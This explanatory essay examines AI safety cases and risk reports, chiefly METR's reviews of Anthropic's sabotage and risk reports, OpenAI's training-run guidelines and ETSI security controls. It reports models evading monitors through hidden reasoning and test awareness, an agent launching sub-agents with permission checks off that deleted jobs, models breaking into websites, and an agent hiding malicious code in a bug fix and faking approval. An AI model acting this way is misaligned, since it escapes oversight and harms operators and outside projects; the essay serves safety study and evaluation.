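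Researchers who work on AI safety cases disagree about how much good the cases will do. Joshua Clymer of Redwood Research, first author of two of the papers on how to build them, expects most of the benefit to come from clearer thinking. His example is that anyone trying to write a complete case has to consider failures too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in use. But he also thinks that, for now, publishing a comprehensive case is more work than it is worth and policy should concentrate on risk reports. His colleague Buck Shlegeris thinks safety researchers in general spend too much effort on scenarios in which companies are willing to accept burdensome precautions. Others reply that because companies want to release their models, they should have to explain why doing so is safe.

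### Stopping the tests too early

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) raise a narrower problem in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*. A company that tests to support a safety case needs only one compelling argument, "at which point testing can stop". It could show that a model lacks dangerous abilities and never test whether its safeguards make it refuse dangerous requests, or the reverse.

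They illustrate the drawback with four models from 2024. To estimate each model's ability, they gave it multiple-choice questions about chemistry that could help someone planning harm. They then rewrote some of the questions as open requests, kept the 39 that a filter classed as unsafe, and counted how often each model helped.

| Model | Correct answers on the chemistry test | Unsafe requests it helped with |
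|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

If a regulator accepted any score up to 80% on the first test, all four models would pass and testing could end. Nobody would then learn that GPT-4o helped with half of the unsafe requests. That would matter a great deal once a more knowledgeable model had the same safeguards. Thirty-nine questions are too few for a definitive assessment, and Bowen and colleagues do not claim to offer one, but the gap between 50% and 15% is large.

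Feakins and colleagues call this a "strawman" of the safety case, because British defence practice requires assurance to continue until a system retires. But Bowen and colleagues described a view and then answered it. They want evaluations to guide decisions about future models as well as support the release of the current one, and they don't object to safety cases as such. A developer could do both if it kept testing after it had enough evidence to pass.

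### Four remedies

The most direct way to counter confirmation bias is to pay someone to argue the opposite. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues recommend doing this through a "risk case", because evaluators may not notice what the developer left out. They model it on the US drug regulator's advisory committees, where outside experts question the evidence, often in public, and then vote. They suggest that regulators fund the opposing experts, so that at least as much expert effort goes into the risk case as into the safety case. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) includes the same recommendation.

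Haddon-Cave wanted the Ministry of Defence to keep the safety case but bring it in-house, shorten it and rename it a "Risk Case", to remind everyone that its purpose was to manage risk and not to assume safety. The York engineers object that the ministry rejected risk cases, but he meant something different by the term and did not propose a second team to argue against the first. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* still uses the old name and the definition he wanted to replace.

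An easier remedy is to appoint a critic. Haddon-Cave cites Timothy Kelly, who warned that a safety case needs one person with the skill to write it and another with the skill to challenge it, and that the second is too often missing. Nimrod had an independent adviser, so giving someone the role is clearly not enough. It would be better to require the critic to produce evidence of their work. Before reading the hospital's case, for example, the critic could list the five ways the chatbot is most likely to hurt a patient.

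Writers can also record defeaters. Barrett and colleagues offer a checklist that includes whether key terms keep the same meaning throughout and whether separate safety cases make compatible assumptions. They also suggest including at least one threat not discussed in the literature, to counter the habit of considering only familiar dangers. This should help with hazards that writers forget. It would have helped less with Nimrod, where the fatal hazard was already marked as open. To protect people in a case like that, someone must be required to close open hazards before the system goes into use.

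Greenblatt proposes a risk report, in which a company compiles the evidence about its current and near-future catastrophic risk without having to conclude that the risk is acceptable. He thinks developers should plausibly still try to write a safety case, include it in the report for others to criticise, and admit when they can no longer argue convincingly for a high degree of safety. After reviewing safety cases in six British industries, Sujan and colleagues (2016) similarly argue that hospitals might do best to use them to set out risks, rather than to show regulators that those risks are acceptable. For the chatbot, the possible defeaters would then become the main part of the document.

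A risk report can leave things out too. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on Anthropic's first risk report, identifies risks missing from the 104-page report and proposes a section called "Risks Not Considered". A risk report also doesn't have to say how much risk is too much, so a company can describe a serious risk frankly, release the model anyway, and still meet the format's requirements. A separate rule has to set that limit, whereas a safety case must state it in its top claim.

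### Whether safety cases prevent accidents

There is little evidence on this question. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill's study for NASA (2017) is among the most direct attempts to find out whether assurance cases work. It collects the claimed benefits and the support for them from published work and interviews with practitioners. Experienced engineers can judge fairly well whether writing a case helped them notice a problem, but they are much less able to say how many accidents would have happened without it. Those who have built careers on the method also have a reason to think well of it.

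Several other sources show only that safety cases are popular. The Health Foundation's *Using safety cases in industry and healthcare* calls them accepted best practice in Britain's safety-critical industries, but an industry can adopt a practice widely without checking whether it works. Even the methods for quantifying confidence have had little testing. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2017) wrote that they knew of little evidence that any of these methods would give practitioners trustworthy results. The methods' inventors usually offered an example in which the answer looked plausible.

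Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, claims that major accidents used to recur in the North Sea oil industry but have ceased since safety cases were introduced. This is a before-and-after comparison, and much else changed at the same time. The Piper Alpha inquiry alone made 105 other recommendations.

Major accidents are so rare that chance can hide a real effect of safety cases or create the appearance of one. Suppose a country has 100 platforms, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major accident in a year, and safety cases halve that chance. Over ten years, the probability of no major accident is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, without safety cases and 0.9995^1,000, or about 61%, with them. A decade without a major accident would therefore be only weak evidence that safety cases worked. Gas leaks and other minor failures are much more common, so researchers could learn more by comparing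 how often they occur at similar sites that adopted safety cases at different times.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins point out that nobody has answered these questions for most other safety activities either. This is a fair reply to anyone who would replace safety cases with something equally untested, but it gives less support to people who cite the record of nuclear power and offshore oil as a reason to bring safety cases to AI, because they are relying on a benefit that nobody has measured.

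### Bad cases or a bad method

Supporters answer most of this criticism by saying that the examples are badly made safety cases. Haddon-Cave himself made this argument in the 2017 speech, where he called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly and blamed the problems on length, obscure language, outsourcing and neglect. Feakins and colleagues likewise read Greenblatt's criticism as a complaint about "paper safety" that their profession has been making for years.

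This reply can't be refuted as it stands, because if an accident is enough to prove that the safety case was bad, no accident can count against the method. To make the reply testable, supporters would have to define a good case before they know how the system performed. They could use existing criteria. Haddon-Cave wanted cases to be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents, and Kelly listed seven traps to avoid. Assessors could grade a few hundred cases against these lists without seeing the safety records, then check whether the systems with better cases had fewer serious failures. If they did not, supporters would need another explanation for the failures.

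The sceptics have better evidence on a second test, which is how often organisations produce a good case at all. The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, found in its audits that organisations had a poor understanding of how to develop and use a robust safety case. Many cases simply stored evidence without connecting it to the claim. The Authority published these criticisms in the manual that also recounts the lessons of Nimrod, so the organisations it regulates should have known better. Together with the railway evidence, this suggests that weak cases are an ordinary result of deadlines, budgets and routine.

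AI companies work under similar pressures, often with less experience of safety cases. It would therefore be reasonable to judge AI safety cases and risk reports by the quality that companies usually achieve.

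## Can reviewers find the faults in a safety case?

Since 2025 Anthropic has published several long arguments about the risks of its own models, and METR has published criticisms of them. Most of these arguments are risk reports, which arrange claims and evidence much as a safety case does. The arguments and METR's reviews are probably the best public test of the sceptics' worry that reviewers will miss whatever the writers missed.

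A reviewer who reads carefully may find that the evidence does not support a claim. The reviewer usually also needs access to the company's systems to find that a statement of fact is wrong.

### The pilot report of 2025

Anthropic's 2025 policy committed the company, once a model passed a certain level of ability, to argue that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment (roughly, a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend). No model had reached that level, so the report Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) released in October was practice, and no decision depended on it.

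The report was about the risk of sabotage by two models already in use, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Its top claim was that there was a very low but not negligible risk of these models acting on their own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic supported this with claims about what the models could do, how they tended to behave and what would stop them from carrying out sabotage.

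One of these, Claim 2, was that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. Models of this kind write out their reasoning before they act. If Opus 4 could not plan complicated sabotage without writing the plan down, a monitor that read its reasoning would have a good chance of catching the plan, and tests for bad intentions would be more trustworthy.

Anthropic traced nine pathways by which sabotage could lead to a catastrophe. It used a similar list of eight in August 2026, which the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, sets out. A misaligned model could:

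- do poor work across much of the company's safety research
- undermine particular pieces of safety research
- hide backdoors in code to help later misaligned models
- poison the training data of later models
- copy itself out of the company and operate independently
- keep running inside the company without permission
- undermine research at other large AI developers
- undermine decisions in major governments

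Anthropic gave the unredacted report to its internal Stress-Testing Team and to METR. The internal reviewers, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, accepted the overall conclusion. METR asked for more evidence and received it in writing and in conversation. Both the report and the review went through several revisions.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low and found the evidence reasonably complete, but criticised Claim 2 as imprecise about which tasks it covered. A model that cannot hide a long plan may still be able to hide a simple thought about a misaligned goal, or about whether someone is testing it. Similarly, a person who cannot do long division in their head can still decide to tell a lie without writing anything down. METR therefore thought Anthropic might be overconfident about the model's good behaviour and the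 reliability of monitoring.

This fault was in one of the main claims, but it lowered METR's confidence only slightly. METR still considered hidden misaligned reasoning unlikely, because of its experience with earlier models and the limited abilities of Opus 4. It also recommended that Anthropic track incidents, run additional tests and filter its training data.

### Two reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

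By February 2026, Anthropic had determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but said that this was becoming difficult to rule out and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It had already promised to write a sabotage report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it published one for Opus 4.6.

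Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* first argues that experience with earlier models and training methods gave little reason to expect dangerous goals. It then claims that Anthropic's alignment assessment, a set of tests and investigations of the model's behaviour, found no dangerous and coherent goals, and that the model could not have undermined the assessment, partly because it was unreliable on complex tasks.

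METR received the unredacted report and other material, and published its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* in March 2026. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, since evaluation awareness (a model's ability to recognise a test) may have improved the results. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more like it. It considered several subclaims weak without more analysis and experiments.

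These are reasons to doubt the evidence, but they do not show that the model was dangerous. METR added that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic did not have that evidence when it decided to release the model.

Anthropic gave METR a revised report on 3 March, and METR reviewed that version separately. METR expected the public report to change in the same way, but advised readers to use its review of the original. This was good practice, because a review of only the corrected report would not have shown how many corrections the original needed.

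METR's next review, in May, was much more critical. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claimed that there was a very low risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR again saw non-public material and concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim.

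Many of the problems were in a survey of how people inside Anthropic used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. Its own earlier research had also found that people answer such questions inaccurately. In addition, Anthropic had counted missing answers as "no".

Some of these faults matter more than others. Suppose a company asks 20 researchers whether a model could replace a colleague, and 19 say no while one leaves the question blank. If the company reports 20 noes, the upper limit on the share of all its researchers who would say yes is about 14%, at 95% confidence. With 19 noes, it is about 15%. The miscount makes little difference, although it suggests that nobody checked the summary against the answers. The small sample is a bigger problem, and even a perfect survey would measure researchers' opinions of the model rather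 than its abilities.

METR also found that Anthropic's argument considered what would happen if AI fully automated research, but did not allow for AI greatly speeding up AI research before that point. If researchers work three times as fast with AI, a company's models could improve faster than its safeguards, even though the company still employs all its researchers.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of evidence from after the release, including its own evaluations of the model and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. Anthropic then planned changes to the report, and METR covered those changes in an updated review.

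So METR had judged whether the argument was sound and, separately, whether the conclusion was true. Someone who hears only that METR agreed the risk was very low would not learn that the report had failed to establish this. Under the burden of proof that supporters of safety cases propose, the May verdict would have meant that the case had failed and that Anthropic should not release the model until it wrote a better case.

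### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August. The 186-page report covers the models Anthropic was using on 15 July, including Mythos 5 (its most capable model available to selected customers) and an unreleased model called Model 2.

The misalignment section has become much more like a formal safety case. Anthropic divides misalignment into three types: known problems, unknown problems that are pervasive (they would appear across a wide range of inputs) and unknown problems that depend on the context (they would appear only in conditions that testing could easily miss). As thezvi describes it, the risk from each type is a product of three factors, so the total is

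R = Σ pᵢ × hᵢ × uᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that type i occurs, hᵢ is the harm to expect if it does, and uᵢ is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic does not put numbers into the formula. Instead it argues for eight claims, which appear in the contents of the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Thezvi went through them one by one.

| Anthropic's claim | Thezvi's response |
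|---|---|
| 1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act or reason covertly | Probably true for now, but the evidence comes from tests that a covert model might recognise |
| 2. Known misalignment will do little harm | Reasonable for catastrophes, though Anthropic may rely too much on the misbehaviour being unsystematic |
| 3. Unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Probably true, but evaluation awareness could weaken the tests more than Anthropic allows |
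| 4. Unknown misalignment that depends on context will do little harm | Probably true, but the argument is mostly an appeal to experience |
| 5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Not convincing, especially on stopping future models from copying themselves out |
| 6. They are somewhat likely to prevent one from unknown pervasive misalignment | Wrong, because safeguards are unlikely to stop what nobody has detected |
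| 7. The list of threats is sufficient | Wrong, because ruling out eight pathways does not rule out everything else |
| 8. The risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | If so, the total cannot be lower than "low" |

The objection to Claim 6 is that the factors in the formula may not be independent. Suppose pervasive misalignment has a 1% chance of existing and safeguards normally prevent 90% of the harm, so the last factor is 0.1. Misalignment that went unnoticed throughout training and testing may also go unnoticed by the monitors. The last factor would then be close to 1, and this part of the risk would be nearly ten times as large.

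Claim 1 causes a similar difficulty. Anthropic accepts that many of the other claims would fail if the models did have strong covert abilities. The claims therefore support one another less than their number suggests.

Any careful reader could check Thezvi's point about Claim 8. Anthropic wrote that its claims together implied a "very low" risk, but that it was choosing "low" out of caution. If one part of the risk is already low, the whole cannot be very low, so caution does not explain the rating. Thezvi is one commentator and an admitted "tough crowd", and settling some of these objections would require inside knowledge. Still, a member of the public found several apparent faults in the published text, which is a good reason to publish it.

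Anthropic also included Claude's review of the assessment. According to thezvi, who shares the concern, Claude warned that a developer who knows what the alignment tests measure may end up training models to do well on them. It is mildly encouraging that an AI would criticise its maker's argument, but a review by one of the company's own models is hardly independent.

#### Facts that readers of the argument could not check

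The most serious corrections in the August report were factual. From May 2025 to April 2026, traffic from the outside contractors who rate and test Anthropic's models ran without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security specialist's reading of the report, puts the traffic at roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the log of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

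This gap already existed when Anthropic wrote its February report, but the company did not account for it. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR's May review was about automated research, so it would not have found the problem. But a biosecurity expert reading the relevant section might well have missed it too. The report would have described the classifiers, and the expert would have had to send a test request through a contractor's account to learn that they were off. Similarly, a reviewer at the hospital who reads that the chatbot has a filter for drug doses can't tell whether the filter is on until someone asks the live chatbot for a dose.

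Another incident was discovered only because it did damage. An Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. Automated monitoring covered none of this. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

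Monitoring was thin elsewhere too. According to ai.rud.is, the hacking incidents that contributed to the higher misalignment rating all happened in a type of internal traffic where the monitor read 0.2% of requests. Thezvi adds that one of Anthropic's evaluations gave models unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and that models broke into real websites three times. Anthropic noticed only when the events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

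Outsiders found more problems when they ran tests. A METR employee spent three weeks in February and March attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed. In late July, AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models, which had internet access and ran without the usual safeguards. In ten runs, a model acted against real targets. In the worst case, an agent hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for an open-source project, then used a second account to fake approval for it.

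Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions in AISI's test. Anthropic raised its misalignment rating mainly because of this result, even though it had not yet seen the transcripts and thought its formal argument probably still supported "very low".

#### METR's review in November

METR had much better access for its review of the August section on automated research. Anthropic gave it a private version of the report and extensive other data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

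METR's main complaint in May had been about a weak survey, but now it disputed whether the models were still on the safer side of a threshold Anthropic had set. Anthropic also had less evidence than before, because its best tests had become too easy to measure further improvement in the models.

### Anthropic's rules for external review

Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months under the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risk. It calls external review of these reports an experiment and says it will "work toward" making it a regular practice. The firm commitment is much narrower, since a full external review is compulsory only if both of these conditions hold:

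- The report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automating AI research.
- The report is "significantly redacted", meaning that readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions.

A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase. Doubling means two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's illustration, if computing power and better methods together normally bring a ninefold gain each year, the gain would have to reach about 81-fold a year.

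In July Anthropic clarified that its threshold would not be crossed if AI contributed a great deal but other factors slowed down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. So a model could do a large share of the company's research without crossing the threshold. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it had been crossed, because they would need to know how fast the research would have gone without AI.

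Anthropic judges whether a model is highly capable. Its chief executive, the official responsible for the policy, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust (an independent body that helps choose the board) can each judge that a report is significantly redacted. Since April the Trust has also been able to request a review of any risk report, even if the two conditions don't hold. According to thezvi, it had not requested one for the August report, and thezvi thinks it should next time.

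Anthropic selects the reviewers after consulting the board, and the Trust must approve them. Reviewers need experience in testing for dangerous abilities and must know how such tests can mislead. The reviewing organisation and the individuals doing the review must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals must not have close personal relationships with anyone who works there.

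Reviewers see nearly everything, because Anthropic may withhold only what the law forbids it to share or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights. Anthropic can divide the sections among several reviewers, as long as at least one sees each section. The reviewers then write a public report on whether the information was adequate, whether the reasoning was sound, where they disagree, what would reduce the risk, and whether Anthropic's redactions were justified. They must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise publish what they like.

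METR has sometimes worked under less generous terms than these. For its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR used only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions. They call the review relatively lightweight and expect different terms in future.

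The main weakness is that external reviewers receive a risk report only after the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy have approved it, along with any plans to deploy or develop models that depend on it. Once approved, the report goes to the board and the Trust, and the reviewers receive it within a week of that. Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. It says it will try to have the external review finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, but the executives would still have decided before the review began.

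The policy does not specify what happens if the reviewers reject the argument. Anthropic wants their judgement to "carry significant weight" with the public and its staff, so a rejection would put pressure on the company by embarrassing it. That pressure may be considerable for a company that sells itself on safety. At least 200 employees also see the full report and could object if the public version misled people.

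### OpenAI's rules for training runs

OpenAI has concentrated on internal criticism before a decision is made. On 28 September 2026 it published guidelines for frontier reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a score. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says the company should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star", because new and unexpected abilities make it harder to argue for the safety of AI than for that of aviation or nuclear power.

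The documentation covers training, containment and monitoring, each of which 卜 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a detailed Chinese account of the guidelines. OpenAI's staff and AI agents look for faulty training tasks that would reward a model for cheating, and track whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test. Security teams keep attacking the environment the model runs in, and the company stores a tamper-proof record of the agents' actions. The monitors need to catch nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour.

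Someone outside the training team then looks for faults in the argument, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissent report on both. The training team has to reply. The dissenter's role is close to that of the critic Kelly wanted for safety cases, and the report provides written evidence of the search for faults.

The case and the dissent go to several senior people, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each can veto the run alone, so a head of safety with serious doubts doesn't need to win over colleagues who want the results. However, the reviewers all work for the company that wants the model and read the same documents, so they could easily miss the same faults.

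The guidelines also address the July incident, in which on-call staff saw the agents' message board and let the run continue. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the affected run should pause automatically. A discovery that could invalidate the safety argument, such as a new security flaw, should trigger a plan to pause every run that depends on that argument. This is much the same idea as a dynamic safety case.

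Senior leaders answer for the safety argument and for the response to any incident, and both count in their performance reviews. This should make them take the work seriously, but it also gives them a reason to describe an incident as minor. Perhaps for that reason, OpenAI wants internal oversight bodies to see the safety case and auditors to have enough access to check it. It also plans to publish the findings of investigations into serious incidents.

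#### How far OpenAI has applied them

OpenAI said in September that it was already applying the guidelines and expected to revise them. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reported that the company announced a pause in training its latest models the same day, after more reports of agents reaching sensitive areas and behaving unexpectedly.

The clearest progress is on automatic stops. On 18 November, OpenAI described its safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training now runs without an internet connection and stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. In August, its staff still had up to 30 minutes to decide whether an alert was false.

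Much less public evidence exists about the parts that depend on argument. OpenAI does not appear to have published a completed safety case for a training run, a dissent report or an account of anyone using the veto. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the dissents are thorough or rushed. Outside evaluators' access also looks narrower than the company first promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

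In October, OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that they acted within the company's norms and that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. Their account is one side of a dispute. But a written dissent is only useful if its writer feels safe to be blunt, so OpenAI has a particular reason to reassure its staff.

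#### Google DeepMind's internal reviews

Google DeepMind announced in September 2025 that it would review a safety case before the external launch of a model that reached one of its critical capability levels. At these levels, a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The company extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models with advanced abilities in AI research. OpenAI's July incident showed why this extension is important. Senior councils within Google DeepMind approve its response when a model reaches an alert threshold.

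On paper, this is closer to a traditional safety case than Anthropic's risk reports are, because the review comes before the launch and directly informs it. But the reviewers are internal, and the public has seen much less of their reasoning. Google did take part in the cross-company exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

### Did a review ever change a deployment?

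METR found real faults in every Anthropic report for which its detailed criticisms are described above, including one in a central claim and one serious enough to invalidate the argument. This record does not fit Leveson's fear that reviewers simply adopt the writer's point of view. However, the share of faults METR found is unknown because nobody knows how many the reports contained.

Two reviewers working separately could provide an estimate of how many faults a safety case contains. Suppose one finds 12 faults and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The second reviewer found half of the faults that the first did, which suggests that the second found about half of all the faults. The total would then be about 20, and the two have found 16 of them. The estimate will be too low if some faults are hard for everyone to see, as the contractors' missing classifiers were. Anthropic could test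 for those by secretly planting a few false statements in a draft and counting how many its reviewers catch.

No outside review of one of these documents is publicly known to have delayed or stopped a deployment. The pilot covered models that were already on sale. Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks before the March review, and it stayed in use after METR found in May that the argument about automated research was inadequate. METR's reviews of the August report came out more than two months after the report did. The known effects of METR's reviews of the arguments are changes to the text, though Anthropic may have changed other things privately.

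Companies did change their plans for other reasons. Anthropic held Mythos 5 back from general release because its own pre-launch tests found a large jump in hacking ability. It later released Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards, to the public. OpenAI slowed its training in August after the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's critical threshold for hacking. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, describes the company moving resources towards safety at the same time. These decisions followed a test result or an incident, which fits Greenblatt's prediction that evidence of danger influences people more than a verdict on a document does.

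METR agreed each time that the risk was low, so it gave Anthropic no strong reason to withdraw a model, and it would be unfair to conclude that the reviews failed. No reviewer has yet said publicly that one of these models is too dangerous to use, so nobody knows how a company would respond if one did.

The harder problem is that METR's agreement, in both March and May, rested partly on what had happened since the release of Opus 4.6. This was sensible for a model that was probably harmless, but a company cannot rely on the first weeks of public use to check a model that might cause a catastrophe in those weeks. Reviewers would have to finish reviewing such a model before its release, and the company would have to say in advance which findings would stop the release.

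## Can security controls be verified while the guidance is unfinished?

An assessor who checks security controls has less freedom than METR, which could agree with Anthropic's conclusion, reject the argument for it and explain both positions at length. The hospital's manager wants to know whether the chatbot meets a requirement, and expects any competent assessor to give the same answer.

We can therefore call a control verifiable if two competent assessors, given the same evidence, would reach the same verdict. This tests only consistency, since two assessors using the same bad checklist can agree and both be wrong about the danger. But if competent assessors often disagree, the verdict depends heavily on which one the hospital hired.

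A principle alone rarely passes this test. ETSI's second principle is to design an AI system for security as well as functionality and performance. One assessor might accept two pages of design notes as proof, while another might want a full analysis of possible attacks, and neither would have misread the principle. The numbered provisions under each principle are narrower, but they still contain words such as "thorough", "comprehensive" and "appropriate".

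### From a principle to a repeatable check

Guidance becomes easier to check as its writers add detail, usually in the order below. The example uses invented figures and ETSI's rule that organisations shall "regularly" review the AI security content of their staff training.

| What the guidance adds | What it might look like for staff training |
|---|---|
| A precise requirement | The hospital reviews the material every six months, and within 30 days of a serious new threat |
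| Worked examples | A sample record from a hospital that added a lesson on instructions hidden in PDFs |
| A test procedure | The assessor takes the last four review records and compares them with the dated versions of the material |
| A pass criterion | No gap is longer than six months, and every recorded change appears in the material |
| Trained assessors | Every assessor has practised on the same sample records |
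| Data on agreement | Twenty assessors have judged one hospital's records separately, and someone has published the results |

In TR 104 128, the guide that contains the hospital chatbot scenario, ETSI explains that "regularly" in this rule means as often as the risks and the operation of the system require. That can range from continuously for high risks to once a year for lower ones. If the hospital last reviewed its training 11 months ago, an assessor has to decide how risky the chatbot is before deciding whether the hospital has passed.

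Training assessors is a separate task from writing the rules. In June 2026 ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published *Technical Competence Requirements For CRA Notified Bodies*. The CRA is the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, and notified bodies are the outside organisations that governments designate to check products under such laws. ETSI's AI standard is much briefer on this subject, requiring only that security testers have "technical skills relevant to their AI systems".

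Data on agreement is the last thing to arrive, and it is easy to misread. Suppose two assessors separately judge the same 100 controls. They both pass 80, both fail 5 and disagree about the other 15, so they agree 85% of the time. But one of them passed 88 controls in total and the other passed 87. Two people who passed controls at those rates without looking at any evidence would agree about 78% of the time, because 0.88 × 0.87 + 0.12 × 0.13 ≈ 0.781. A common statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

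κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of controls on which the assessors agreed and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Here κ is about 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The reason is easy to see in the failures. At least one assessor failed 20 of the controls, and they agreed on only 5 of those. A hospital that relies on one assessor to find its weak controls should care much more about that figure than about the 85%.

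Testing ETSI's standard this way would take fairly little work. Twenty or thirty assessors could each spend a few days on the same set of records, and the provisions they disagreed on most would be the ones to rewrite.

### Three provisions at the hospital

For each provision, TR 104 128 describes the risk, gives example measures and lists further reading. The examples cover four scenarios: a chatbot app, a fraud-detection model, a company selling access to a large language model, and a small organisation that develops an open-access model. ETSI says the guide can help people write test plans, but that how to verify each provision is outside its scope. Organisations can also meet the provisions in ways the guide doesn't mention.

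This helps with some provisions far more than others.

#### Publishing hashes

The rule that developers release hashes for the model components they share is easy to check. With the common SHA-256 method, a hash is a 256-bit code, usually written as 64 characters, and there is no known practical way to make a second file with the same hash. An assessor downloads the file, computes its hash and compares it with the published one. Any assessor with the same file will get the same hash.

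The hospital can't compute a hash for the chatbot's model, though, because it rents access over the internet and never receives the file. ETSI's guide therefore marks this provision "Not applicable" for chatbot apps. It suggests that the model company keep hashes internally and provide them when another firm hosts the model. To tell whether the company has changed the model, the hospital has to rely on the company's version labels.

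If the hospital instead downloaded an openly released model and ran it on its own servers, it could check the hash itself. The guide recommends publishing hashes on the developer's website and code repository as well as on the sites that distribute models. This helps because an attacker who can replace a file on one site might also be able to replace the hash next to it. A matching hash shows that the file has not changed since the hash was computed. It shows who made the file only if the hash came from a source the hospital trusts, and it does not rule out a backdoor that was already in the model when the hash was computed.

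Even here, assessors could disagree about what the rule covers. For example, the hospital might give a neighbouring hospital its system prompt and the searchable index of leaflets that the chatbot consults. ETSI's standard does not define "model components", so one assessor might want a hash for the index, while another might cite the words "not applicable" in the guide to argue that it doesn't need one. The check is repeatable, but someone still has to specify which files need it.

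#### "Proportionate protections" for confidential weights

Where training data or model weights could be confidential, developers must put "proportionate protections" in place. ETSI's guide has no separate advice on this and refers readers to its examples for sensitive data in general, which include AES-256 encryption for stored data, multi-factor authentication, role-based access, and alerts when someone downloads an unusual amount. An assessor can check whether each measure exists, but the guide doesn't explain which measures are enough for a given model.

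The chatbot's main weights are on the model company's computers, so protecting them is the company's job. But suppose the hospital uses real patients' messages to train the small classifier that flags signs of a heart attack. Those messages are confidential, and the classifier's weights may be too, because attackers can sometimes recover training data from a model.

Suppose an extra protection costs £20,000 a year and reduces the yearly chance of a theft from 2% to 0.5%. If a theft would do £1 million of harm, the protection prevents an expected £15,000 of harm a year, which is less than it costs. If a theft would do £3 million of harm, it prevents an expected £45,000 a year and is worth buying. Two assessors who agree on every technical fact could therefore disagree about whether the protection is worth buying because they value patients' privacy differently.

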